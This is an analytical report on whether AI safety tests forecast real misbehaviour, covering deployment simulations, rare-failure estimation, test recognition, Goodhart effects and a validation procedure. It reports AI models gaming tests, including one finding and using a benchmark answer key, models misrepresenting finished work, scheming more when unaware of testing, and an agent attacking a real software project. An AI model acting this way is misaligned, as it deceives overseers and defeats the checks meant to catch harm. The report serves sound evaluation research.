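Preregistering a study means publicly filing its forecasts and methods before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust them to fit. The team preregistered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

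During the analysis, the team found two mistakes, and correcting them made the simulation look worse. The difficult-prompt forecasts contained a programming error. Someone had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

The table shows the average score difference at each stage, in the same units as before.

| Stage | Against previous rate | p | Against difficult prompts | p |
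|---|---|---|---|---|
| March forecasts | +4.8 | 0.64 | −5.8 | 0.13 |
| April forecasts | −7.8 | 0.20 | −9.2 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts, mistakes corrected | +3.2 | 0.66 | −6.1 | 0.047 |

The mistyped rate, one wrong number in 20, accounts for the whole change from −7.8 to +3.2 and so changed which method did better on average. With 74 as the previous rate, the baseline missed the observed 322.3 by so much that the simulation's poor forecast of 127.2 looked like a success.

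The forecasts the team filed before the release did not significantly beat either baseline, even with the mistakes that favoured the simulation. The April changes improved the forecasts on average, but not in every case. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which implies 46.6 violations per 100,000. The observed rate was 63.4, and the April forecast of 36.5 was further from it than the system card estimate.

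### Environment errors and traffic errors

OpenAI reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, where the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation also got the direction of change wrong, since the behaviour had become three times as common since GPT-5.2.

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for example in how its tools respond, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on real GPT-5.4 conversations. Any difference between the simulated and real replies must come from the environment or from chance. They then compared these simulated replies with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2 conversations, which isolates the effect of the change in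 how people used the model.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, which is encouraging because developers can improve their software more easily than they can predict how people will use a new model. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. It has since fixed the mismatch, but the fix can only be tested on another release.

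Misbehaviour rates also change while a model is in use. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. OpenAI adjusts the models' instructions after release, and people's questions change too. A forecast based on several months of old conversations may therefore be out of date even if the simulation is accurate. The team now thinks it should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

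### Do the conversations look like tests?

Another advantage of real conversations over written tests is that they rarely look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked it to classify each one as real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 98.9–100% of the records from standard tests. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated conversations. The usual signs of a standard test were exam-style questions and requests for a file with a name like "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified involved school assignments or people trying out the model's abilities.

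A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning. They found statements that it might be in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, but in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on two groups of alignment tests. They found reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model in 0.12% of real conversations and in up to 76% of test runs. The rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures.

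These results make it less likely that GPT-5.2 behaved well in the simulation only because it recognised a test. They are less reassuring about what a model leaves out of its written reasoning, and a more capable model might notice subtler signs of a test. According to one reply in a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, models tend to mention being tested when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly. This happens in real use too, so a few such remarks are normal.

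### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't see private ChatGPT conversations, so the team repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The team also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, and was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

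Sheahan and Carroll ran a similar analysis with five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could use such forecasts to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but they are too imprecise to reliably detect a doubling in a rate.

They also ranked the five models within each category, which removes the effect of some failures being more common than others. The WildChat rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with the rankings from real use. This is better evidence that WildChat can distinguish between models than the similarity between its overall ranking and Petri's, because it compares WildChat with real use. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared in the WildChat results at about the real rate, even though the conversations were recorded before that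 model existed.

Forecasts based on WildChat had errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, as in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 that Sheahan and Carroll give for all misalignment categories. They may have averaged the two figures differently, since a few very large errors can dominate an ordinary average. Larger errors in these six categories are unsurprising, because old chats contain few long tasks with tools.

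Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the grader didn't see this reasoning, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, presumably because the final reply alone rarely shows that the model had doubts.

### Simulated work for coding agents

Agents are harder to simulate because they change things as they work. An agent might edit a file, run a program and act on the result hundreds of times in a single task. A developer can't safely let an unreleased model do this on live systems, so the team used another language model to simulate the tools. That model could consult the original record of the task, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

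To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulation 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about the same as guessing. The team had repeatedly revised the simulator's instructions to fool GPT-5.4, so a different judge might do better.

GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real work. This supports the method, but the comparison wasn't a forecast because GPT-5.4 was already in use. The team also forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent, but they didn't report checking that forecast after release.

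OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking scenarios, however, Astra tried to deliver malicious code far more often than Sol. Both results can be right, because ordinary coding work rarely resembles a hacking exercise. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning, so part of the drop in flags might be due to misbehaviour that monitors missed.

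### Later forecasts without a later check

The GPT-5.4 study would be more convincing if OpenAI had repeated it for the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contained new forecasts and described the method as still experimental and sometimes significantly biased. But by the time of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with real use.

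The harassment forecast was about 56 violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet OpenAI expected Sol to produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. Most of the difference probably comes from the change in method, not from the models. To keep forecasts checkable, a developer could store the old version of the simulation and grader and run both the old and new versions on at least one release.

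OpenAI's forecasting shows signs of progress. When the company simulated GPT-5.5 on its own real conversations, the median error was only a factor of 1.2. It also now compares simulations with each other, as in the tests of direction, and on that basis forecast that Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and roughly 40% fewer bad responses about mental health. It tested each category at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance.

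### Extrapolating to rare failures

Deployment simulation can't measure a failure that is too rare to appear in the sample. A model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. Researchers have tried to use the probabilities of possible replies, instead of single replies, to estimate how often such failures happen.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this probability for each request in a small test and looked at how the highest ones grew as the number of requests increased. If p is the probability of failure for the worst request in n, they assume that

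−ln(−ln p) ≈ a + b × ln n

They fit this line to the ten riskiest requests and extend it to larger numbers. On the line, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing a failure and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Another fall of a third gives 3.07, which means a forecast of about 4.6% for the worst request in 10,000. The same step again gives about 13% for the worst in 100,000.

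Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of test sizes, the average error in forecasting the worst request was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests was wrong by a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

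These are large errors, but knowing that a risk is nearer to one in a thousand than one in a billion could still affect the decision whether to release a model. The method's main weakness is that it assumes people will make the same kinds of requests after release as in the test. Jones and colleagues drew both sets of requests from the same artificial source, so they did not test what happens when users or attackers change their approach.

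To use this method, a researcher first needs the probability of failure for each request, and measuring a very small one directly takes thousands of replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the cost by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They made it by altering the model's internal activity so that it refused less often. Then they corrected for the alteration:

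estimated probability = average of [harmful × P(reply from original) ÷ P(reply from unsafe version)]

Here "harmful" is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. If the unsafe version is 10,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. If half of the sampled replies are like this and the rest are harmless, the estimate for the original model is 0.5 ÷ 10,000, or one in 20,000. The method matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

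Their direct measurements show how misleading a single reply can be. When they took only the most likely reply to each of 313 dangerous requests, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. More sampling could also change how models ranked: Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but more after about 1,000 samples per request.

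Small changes in wording also had large effects. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The worst of 25 rewordings raised the chance to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore nearly useless for forecasting the model's answers to everyone who asks roughly the same thing.

Angell and colleagues instead combined estimates for many wordings, and found that the estimates for 30% of the wordings predicted the worst risks among the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test because they split the wordings at random, so most requests in the second group had close paraphrases in the first. They also studied only small models and single replies. A developer could use the method on its own larger models, but outsiders usually can't, because it requires access to a model's internal workings.

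Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid that requirement in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* by working towards a rare failure in stages. For example, they find the prompts that produce the most extreme tenth of replies, then search near those prompts for the most extreme tenth again. After three stages, the remaining replies represent about one in a thousand of the original distribution. They use this method to estimate how often models write extremely long replies, sometimes with only 200 queries. But their prompts are strings of words generated from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

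## Which lessons carry over from returns to incidents

The argument from stock returns to AI incidents has five steps:

1. Many variables that predicted the equity premium in published studies did worse than the historical average on new data.
2. The main causes were selection, hindsight, estimation error and relations that changed.
3. People who build and choose AI safety indicators work under conditions that invite the same faults.
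4. Misbehaviour and incidents resemble returns closely enough for those faults to do similar damage.
5. A safety indicator that fits past models well will therefore tend to forecast worse for future ones, and nobody should rely on it until it has beaten a naive forecast on new outcomes.

The two large re-tests firmly support step 1, although some predictors passed. Step 2 is less settled because economists still disagree about how much each cause contributed, and comparing returns before and after publication only partly separates the causes. This disagreement matters less for AI than one might expect, since all of these causes can also affect safety indicators. If estimation error caused most of the failures in finance, for example, an indicator fitted to three earlier models is more vulnerable to it than a financial ratio with a century of data. Steps 3 to 5 need more argument.

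### Selection among many indicators

Anyone looking for a safety indicator has hundreds of benchmarks to choose from, but very few models with known outcomes to test them on. Suppose a researcher compares 48 unrelated and useless indicators with the misbehaviour rates of ten models. The best indicator will typically correlate at about 0.7 with those rates by luck alone.

Experience with image recognition suggests that this worry may be exaggerated. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) discusses ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures on which researchers competed for years, adapting their methods to earlier results on the same test images. When another team collected new pictures in the same way, the models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer models, although these had benefited from more years of adaptation.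 The team therefore attributed the drop to subtle differences between the two sets of pictures, not to selection.

But ImageNet had about 100 test images for each of 1,000 classes, so chance moves a model's error rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, and choosing the model with the best score did little to select for luck. A study of incidents has only one observation per model, and each model may have caused few incidents or none. Selection should therefore be a serious problem when choosing between indicators on a short list of models, though a small one when choosing between models on a very large test.

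The ImageNet result suggests that rankings carry over to new data better than scores. A safety indicator might correctly show which of two models misbehaves more even if its forecasts of their misbehaviour rates are far off.

### Comparison with a naive forecast

OpenAI's deployment simulation correlated strongly with the real misbehaviour rates, yet on average it didn't beat the previous rate.

Sociologists had a similar experience with the Fragile Families Challenge, which Freiesleben and Zezulka also describe. Researchers had followed more than 4,200 families for 15 years. In 2017, teams submitted 160 models that used these data to predict how the children were doing at age 15. The organisers scored each model, with 0 meaning it did no better than predicting the training-data average and 1 meaning perfect forecasts. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades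 and 0.03 for whether a parent had been laid off. Without the comparison to the average, people could easily have assumed that so much data must produce good forecasts.

A tester can make a naive forecast even for new kinds of failure, by using the share of earlier releases that brought one. If a quarter of them did, an indicator that warns before every release adds nothing to that figure. Naive forecasts may still be least helpful for new kinds of failure, where safety testing matters most. Each new kind has no previous rate, and a baseline of zero will score very well until the first disaster, which is a good reason not to judge an indicator only by its average score.

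### Hindsight in building the test

Testers use past failures to design new tests. After the UK AI Security Institute's incident in July 2026, for example, both the institute and Anthropic built tests that resembled it. If someone later reported that these tests "predicted" the incident because Mythos 5 did badly on them, the claim would rely on hindsight, as the first tests of the consumption-wealth ratio did. Hindsight can also affect the grader, the definition of a failure, or the choice of which past events count as incidents.

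An AI tester mainly wants to catch the next failure, while an economist uses old data to find out whether a predictor would have worked. The tester therefore has good reason to use past incidents when building a test. But to find out how well the test forecasts, its makers have to score it on models and incidents they didn't know about when they built it.

### Relations that change

Developers change their training methods every few months, and users give the models new kinds of work. Conditions in medicine also change, though more slowly. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes every medical prediction model as having an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and ways of recording data change. A safety indicator validated on chatbots in 2024 may no longer be valid when a developer applies it to an agent that works alone for days.

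This argument can be taken too far, since validation would not help at all if every release broke the relation between tests and real use. That relation also has a firmer basis than the one between dividends and returns, because the same model produces the behaviour in both settings. Its answers depend on its training and on what it is given to read, so a tester can look for the particular differences that break the relation, as OpenAI did when it traced most of its largest forecast errors to the simulated environment. Economists who suspect a structural break usually have to wait for more data.

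### How much there is to predict

Return predictors are weak partly because investors compete. Anyone who could forecast the market accurately would trade until most of the profit was gone. Nothing similar limits how much misbehaviour rates can differ between models. In the institute's simulated hacking tasks, attack rates ranged from zero to 60%. A very high R² should therefore make an economist suspicious of a return predictor, but it isn't by itself a reason to doubt a predictor of misbehaviour rates.

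Stronger relations can be detected with far fewer observations. The 46 market predictors in the 2024 re-test had an average true R² of about 0.14% by one estimate. A researcher would need about 5,600 months of data, or more than 450 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a relation that weak. If a safety indicator has a true correlation of 0.8 with misbehaviour rates, ten independent models are enough for the same chance.

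Ten independent models are hard to find, though. A company usually uses similar data and methods for each release, and Bengio and colleagues report that even models from separate developers seem to process information in similar ways. If the forecast errors for twelve releases have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, averaging them is about as informative as averaging two independent errors. Incidents can be related too. All four incidents that Anthropic found in its own cybersecurity tests came from evaluations built by one outside partner and involved a misconfiguration that connected the model to the internet.

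Developers also remove some of the variation themselves. If they refuse to release any model that does badly on a test, the released models will all have similar scores, and those scores will be nearly useless for explaining why some models later misbehave more than others. The test may still have kept the worst models off the market.

Unlike stock returns, incident counts also depend on reporting. If half of the variation in recorded incidents comes from differences in reporting, even a perfect forecast of the true counts will have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the recorded counts. A low correlation with incident records is therefore weaker evidence against a safety indicator than a negative out-of-sample R² is against a return predictor.

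### Reruns and test recognition

Economists can't replay the 1973 oil shock with lower inflation to see which predictors still work, but AI testers can restart a model from the same point, change one fact and count the outcomes. Such experiments can identify causes, which is rarely possible even with decades of market returns. Järviniemi and colleagues used this method to test how Mythos 5 behaved when it had more evidence that its target was a real person.

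Reruns don't increase the number of models, however. Ten thousand runs of one model measure its behaviour in the test very precisely, but they count as one observation when checking whether models that do worse in the test also do worse in use.

They also depend on the model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. A language model can behave differently because it is being tested, whereas share prices in 1973 were unaffected by whether an economist would later use that year in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that a question looked like part of a web-research benchmark, identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it.

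Models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether records of AI work came from tests or real use. Given one record of each kind, the four open models would correctly pick out the test about 80% of the time. Models also often recognise a test without saying so. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

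Recognising a test matters if it changes a model's behaviour, and there is evidence that it does. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they inserted such reasoning.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

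evaluation differential = rate in test-like conditions − rate in conditions like real use

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in real use is below 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the real rate is 5 − (−20), or 25%. Running more tests would never reveal this, because they would all measure the 5% test rate.

If the differential were the same for every model, a forecaster could estimate it once and subtract it. But it is more likely to grow as models get better at recognising tests. Scores would then improve faster than behaviour, which is the dangerous direction for the relation between them to change.

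Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test, but probably can't rule it out. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes replaying records of real work and adding the test request at the end. This makes the surroundings realistic, but some tasks are suspicious in themselves. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test. Developers can also check whether a model mentions being tested more often in evaluations than in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates for its model on most of its safety tests, but warned that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

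### Unequal costs of errors

The out-of-sample R² penalizes a forecast that is five points too high as much as one five points too low. That is reasonable for an investor, who can lose money either way. For a developer, a missed disaster may be a hundred or more times worse than an unnecessary delay.

Suppose delaying a release costs $1 million, an incident would cost $100 million, and the delay would certainly prevent it. The delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of an incident exceeds 1%. If only 5% of warnings are correct, the developer should still act on every one. Yet such an indicator could easily have a worse squared error than a forecast of no incidents.

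These grounds do not excuse every bad indicator. If one release in 20 leads to an incident whether or not the indicator gives a warning, the warning contains no information, however severe the incident would be. The developer might be right to delay, but could have decided that without the indicator.

Some errors do more harm than others, which also weakens the last part of the argument from finance, that nobody should rely on an indicator before it has beaten a naive forecast. An investor who distrusts a predictor can hold a normal amount of stock while waiting for more data. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI policy, in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. An unvalidated indicator can be a good enough reason to take a minor precaution, such as closer monitoring, but it is a much worse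 reason to remove a safeguard.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Traders who learn about a return predictor can remove its profits by trading on it. This is an example of performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it is about. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the formal theory in 2020. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. A video service that predicts you will like a video shows it to you prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. That prediction is self-fulfilling. A prediction can also be self-negating, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty and fills it by sending drivers there.

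In ordinary statistics, a forecaster looks for the model with the smallest error on a fixed set of outcomes. In performative prediction, the outcomes depend on the model in use:

error of a model = its average error on the outcomes that occur when people use that model

The forecaster can then reduce the error either by learning to predict the world as it is or by steering the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

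The problem is much older than machine learning. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because people would react to them. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can still come true if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. Suppose developers take more precautions when they expect more incidents, so that

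incidents = 20 − 0.6 × forecast

Accuracy is a poor goal for a warning meant to prevent what it forecasts. A forecast of 20 incidents would lead to only 8 and look far too high. A forecast of 12.5 would lead to 12.5 and be perfectly accurate, but the public would face 4.5 more incidents than with the first forecast.

Release decisions can break the smoothness condition. If a developer cancels a release whenever the forecast is 10 incidents or more, and otherwise releases a model that causes 20, no single forecast can come true. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster can always make forecasts that are right on average by choosing them partly at random. Here, the forecaster could switch at random between 9.9 and 10. Incidents would then average about 10, as forecast, but each forecast would miss by about 10. Perdomo warns that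 such forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes.

The same problem occurs in hospitals. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that warns doctors when a patient's blood pressure is likely to collapse within six hours. When doctors give fluids and drugs and the pressure holds, the system appears to have overestimated the risk, so better treatment makes its warnings look less accurate.

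They also describe the reverse. A system gives a certain kind of patient a 9% chance of survival, so doctors don't offer those patients a scarce life-support machine. More of them die, and when the hospital updates the system with the new data, it predicts a 0% chance. An AI developer could cause a milder version of this by monitoring most closely where the indicator predicts incidents. It would then find more incidents there, even if the indicator had no predictive value.

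A high score after release can therefore be a bad sign, and a low score can be a good one. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) studied a simple setting where doctors had previously treated every patient alike. It proved that if a medical model's forecast probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the model is useless for their decisions. If its use had changed anyone's outcome, the forecasts would no longer match.

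Something like a prevented incident followed the hacking exercise of July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute used to leave internet access on by default in its cyber tests, and Anthropic reports that the institute no longer does. Anyone who used Mythos 5's behaviour in July to forecast how many real attacks would arise from the institute's later tests would probably have predicted too many, even if the model hadn't changed.

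### Training to the score

Developers can also react by improving the score instead of the behaviour. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people try to use it for control. The better-known version, which came later, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with that wording and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

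*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways in which this can happen, following an earlier classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. All four can affect safety scores:

- **Regressional:** the score is an imperfect measure, so the model with the best score is partly lucky. This is the selection problem again.
- **Extremal:** developers push the score beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. A model that fails none of the test prompts may be far outside that range.
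- **Causal:** the score and the goal have a common cause, so changing the score leaves the goal where it was. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are long because they are informative. Training a model to write longer answers doesn't make them more informative.
- **Adversarial:** the model itself manipulates the measure. The same paper considered its models too weak for this in 2022. Claude Opus 4.6's use of the answer key comes close to it.

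How much damage a target does depends on the errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simplest case:

measure = goal + error

If the errors follow a bell curve, the models with the highest scores are still better than average, though by less than their scores suggest. If very large errors are much more common than very large true differences, the highest scores are mostly error, and among the top scorers a higher score can even be associated with a worse result. A developer who sees an extremely high safety score should therefore find out how the model achieved it before trusting it.

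Goodhart's law and performative prediction overlap, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that they are distinct. In AI safety, performative prediction occurs when a warning leads a developer to repair a model. The forecast changes the outcome, and the score may have been an excellent measure. Goodhart's law applies when a developer trains on the test prompts, which changes the score but may not change the outcome. Both weaken the relation between scores and incidents, even though the repair is a success and training on the test prompts is a failure.

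### A record of the actions taken

To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the developer did after seeing the score. Suppose a company tests 200 AI agents it has prepared for different customers, and 100 pass and 100 fail. The company changes 80 of the failing agents and releases the other 20 as they are. The table uses invented numbers to show how many agents in each group later cause an incident in three scenarios.

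| Version of events | Passed (100 agents) | Failed, then changed (80) | Failed, left alone (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good warning, effective repair | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| False alarm | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Good warning, training to the test | 10 | 32 | 8 |

In both of the first two versions, 10% of the agents that passed the test caused an incident, and so did 10% of those that failed, so the test would look useless to someone who knew only the original results. The record of actions shows that the two versions are very different. With an effective repair, 40% of the failing agents that were left alone caused an incident, four times the rate among those that passed, and the changes prevented most of the incidents that the other failing agents would have caused. In the false alarm, the failing agents that were left alone did no worse than those that passed.

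In the third version, the company trained the 80 agents on the test prompts. They now pass the test but cause incidents as often as the agents left alone. If the company recorded only their new scores, the record would show incidents in 42 of 180 passing agents (23%) and in 40% of failing agents. The test would look mediocre, although it predicted incidents well until the company trained on it. The record therefore needs the original score, the change and the new score.

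The comparison is still uncertain because it relies heavily on the 20 agents left alone, and two incidents among 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%. It may also be biased, because the company didn't choose those 20 at random. If the company left alone the agents that seemed least dangerous, the comparison makes the test look worse than it is.

Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomised trials for hospital warning systems, in which some units use the warnings and others don't. A developer could do the same for minor faults, such as needless questions, by repairing a random half of the affected agents first, but this would be indefensible for dangerous faults. A developer can also keep the unrepaired version and run it in a simulation alongside the repaired one, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without treatment. When a warning stops a release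 entirely, simulation is the only source of evidence, though its results are open to doubt because the agent may recognise that it is being tested.

### Direct tests and statistical correlates

Many AI testers would object to the comparison with return predictors. The dividend-price ratio is only a correlate of later returns, and there would be little reason to use it without its historical record. A behavioural test observes the behaviour directly. After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in an exercise, nobody needed a regression across past models to know it could do so.

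This objection is correct for findings about what a model can do. Vishwarupe and colleagues class such findings as stable, because one clear case is enough to show that a model can do something, even if it recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. However, a test in which nothing went wrong doesn't show that a model is incapable of harm.

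The objection is also partly correct about how often a model misbehaves. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a test score is a good estimate of future performance if the test data are independent of the model, are a random sample of the cases of interest, and are numerous enough. Ordinary sampling theory then justifies the estimate, without any record of earlier models. A random sample of recent conversations comes much closer to meeting these conditions than a list of prompts written to provoke failures. But the conditions may not hold even when they seem to. OpenAI's simulation used a very large sample of real conversations and was still badly wrong in some categories, which the company discovered only by checking the forecasts against the outcomes.

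A direct test has much less of an advantage for incidents, because the number of incidents also depends on how many people use the model, what access they give it, who is watching and whether anyone reports the result. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. A developer who forecasts incidents from a measured attack rate is relying on relationships outside the model, and can only learn whether they hold by comparing earlier forecasts with what happened.

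## A procedure for validating a safety indicator, with a worked example

A developer who wants to compare forecasts with outcomes has to plan the comparison before the outcomes occur. A version of this idea dates from 2024, and standards bodies have since published guidance on parts of it.

### Chan's prediction evaluations

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposes judging how well developers understand a model by asking them to predict its test results. In the paper's main example, a developer needs a regulator's permission to release a model and submits its own test results. The regulator builds similar tests, describes them to the developer in detail and prevents the developer from running them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each one, and the regulator compares the predictions with the results. If the developer is right only about half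 the time, the regulator could demand more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release.

Being right half the time is a misleading standard when most of the answers are the same. If the model fails nine tests in ten, someone who always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time. Chan's other suggestion, which is in effect a naive baseline, works better. He would compare the developer with a control group who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

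Chan also warns that developers will exaggerate every forecast if the regulator penalises underestimates of dangerous capabilities more heavily than overestimates, even though underestimates usually do more harm. He suggests grading developers' reasoning as well, or penalising those who consistently overestimate. It seems simpler to score forecasts with a rule that rewards honest estimates, and to consider the unequal harms only when deciding whether to release.

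Chan acknowledged that a developer might do just as well by running more tests without predicting anything. His proposal also compares tests with other tests, so a good result wouldn't show that either set of tests predicts real use. The procedure below uses outcomes after release instead.

### Official guidance

Official guidance covers how to run a good test more fully than how to check whether the test's predictions came true. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to record whether a benchmark directly measures what they care about, is conceptually related to it, or predicts later outcomes. The paper gives advice on supporting the first two claims but not the third. It also leaves out tests of how likely a model is to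 behave in a certain way, which is what most safety indicators try to measure.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for makers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it promise evaluations with external validity, meaning that the results are a good proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A company can show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real use and how varied it is, without checking whether its past forecasts were correct.

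The Code creates records that would make such a check possible. Signatories must keep descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and records of serious incidents for at least five. They report those incidents to the EU's AI Office, which can also ask for the evaluation records. But in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules. Even a complete record would then cover few independent developers.

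The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft advice on benchmarks in January 2026, which it introduces in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In August it added *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for designing assessments of an AI system's real-world effects. Its newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI, and uplift is the amount by which AI improves people's ability to carry out a task.)

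### The ten steps

1. Define the outcome and the exposure.
2. List every indicator tried.
3. Freeze the indicator, the grader and the rule that turns a test score into a forecast.
4. Choose naive baselines.
5. Fix the scoring rule and the smallest improvement that would matter.
6. Calculate the power of the test.
7. Score the forecasts on later releases.
8. Check whether the result holds across periods, developers and types of use.
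9. Record what developers did in response to warnings.
10. Repeat the test after developers start to rely on the indicator.

The first six come before anyone sees the later outcomes, because each removes a choice that people could otherwise make in the indicator's favour.

### Outcome, exposure and candidates

In this invented example, testers want to forecast how often AI coding agents delete users' files without permission. They have 20 candidate tests, 12 past releases with known outcomes and 8 later releases on which to check a forecast.

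The testers define the outcome as a task in which the agent deletes or overwrites a file that the user hadn't asked it to change. They measure exposure by the number of tasks. Hours of work would also be reasonable, since an agent that works longer has more chances to delete something. The testers choose between tasks and hours before seeing the results so that they can't pick whichever makes the indicator look better.

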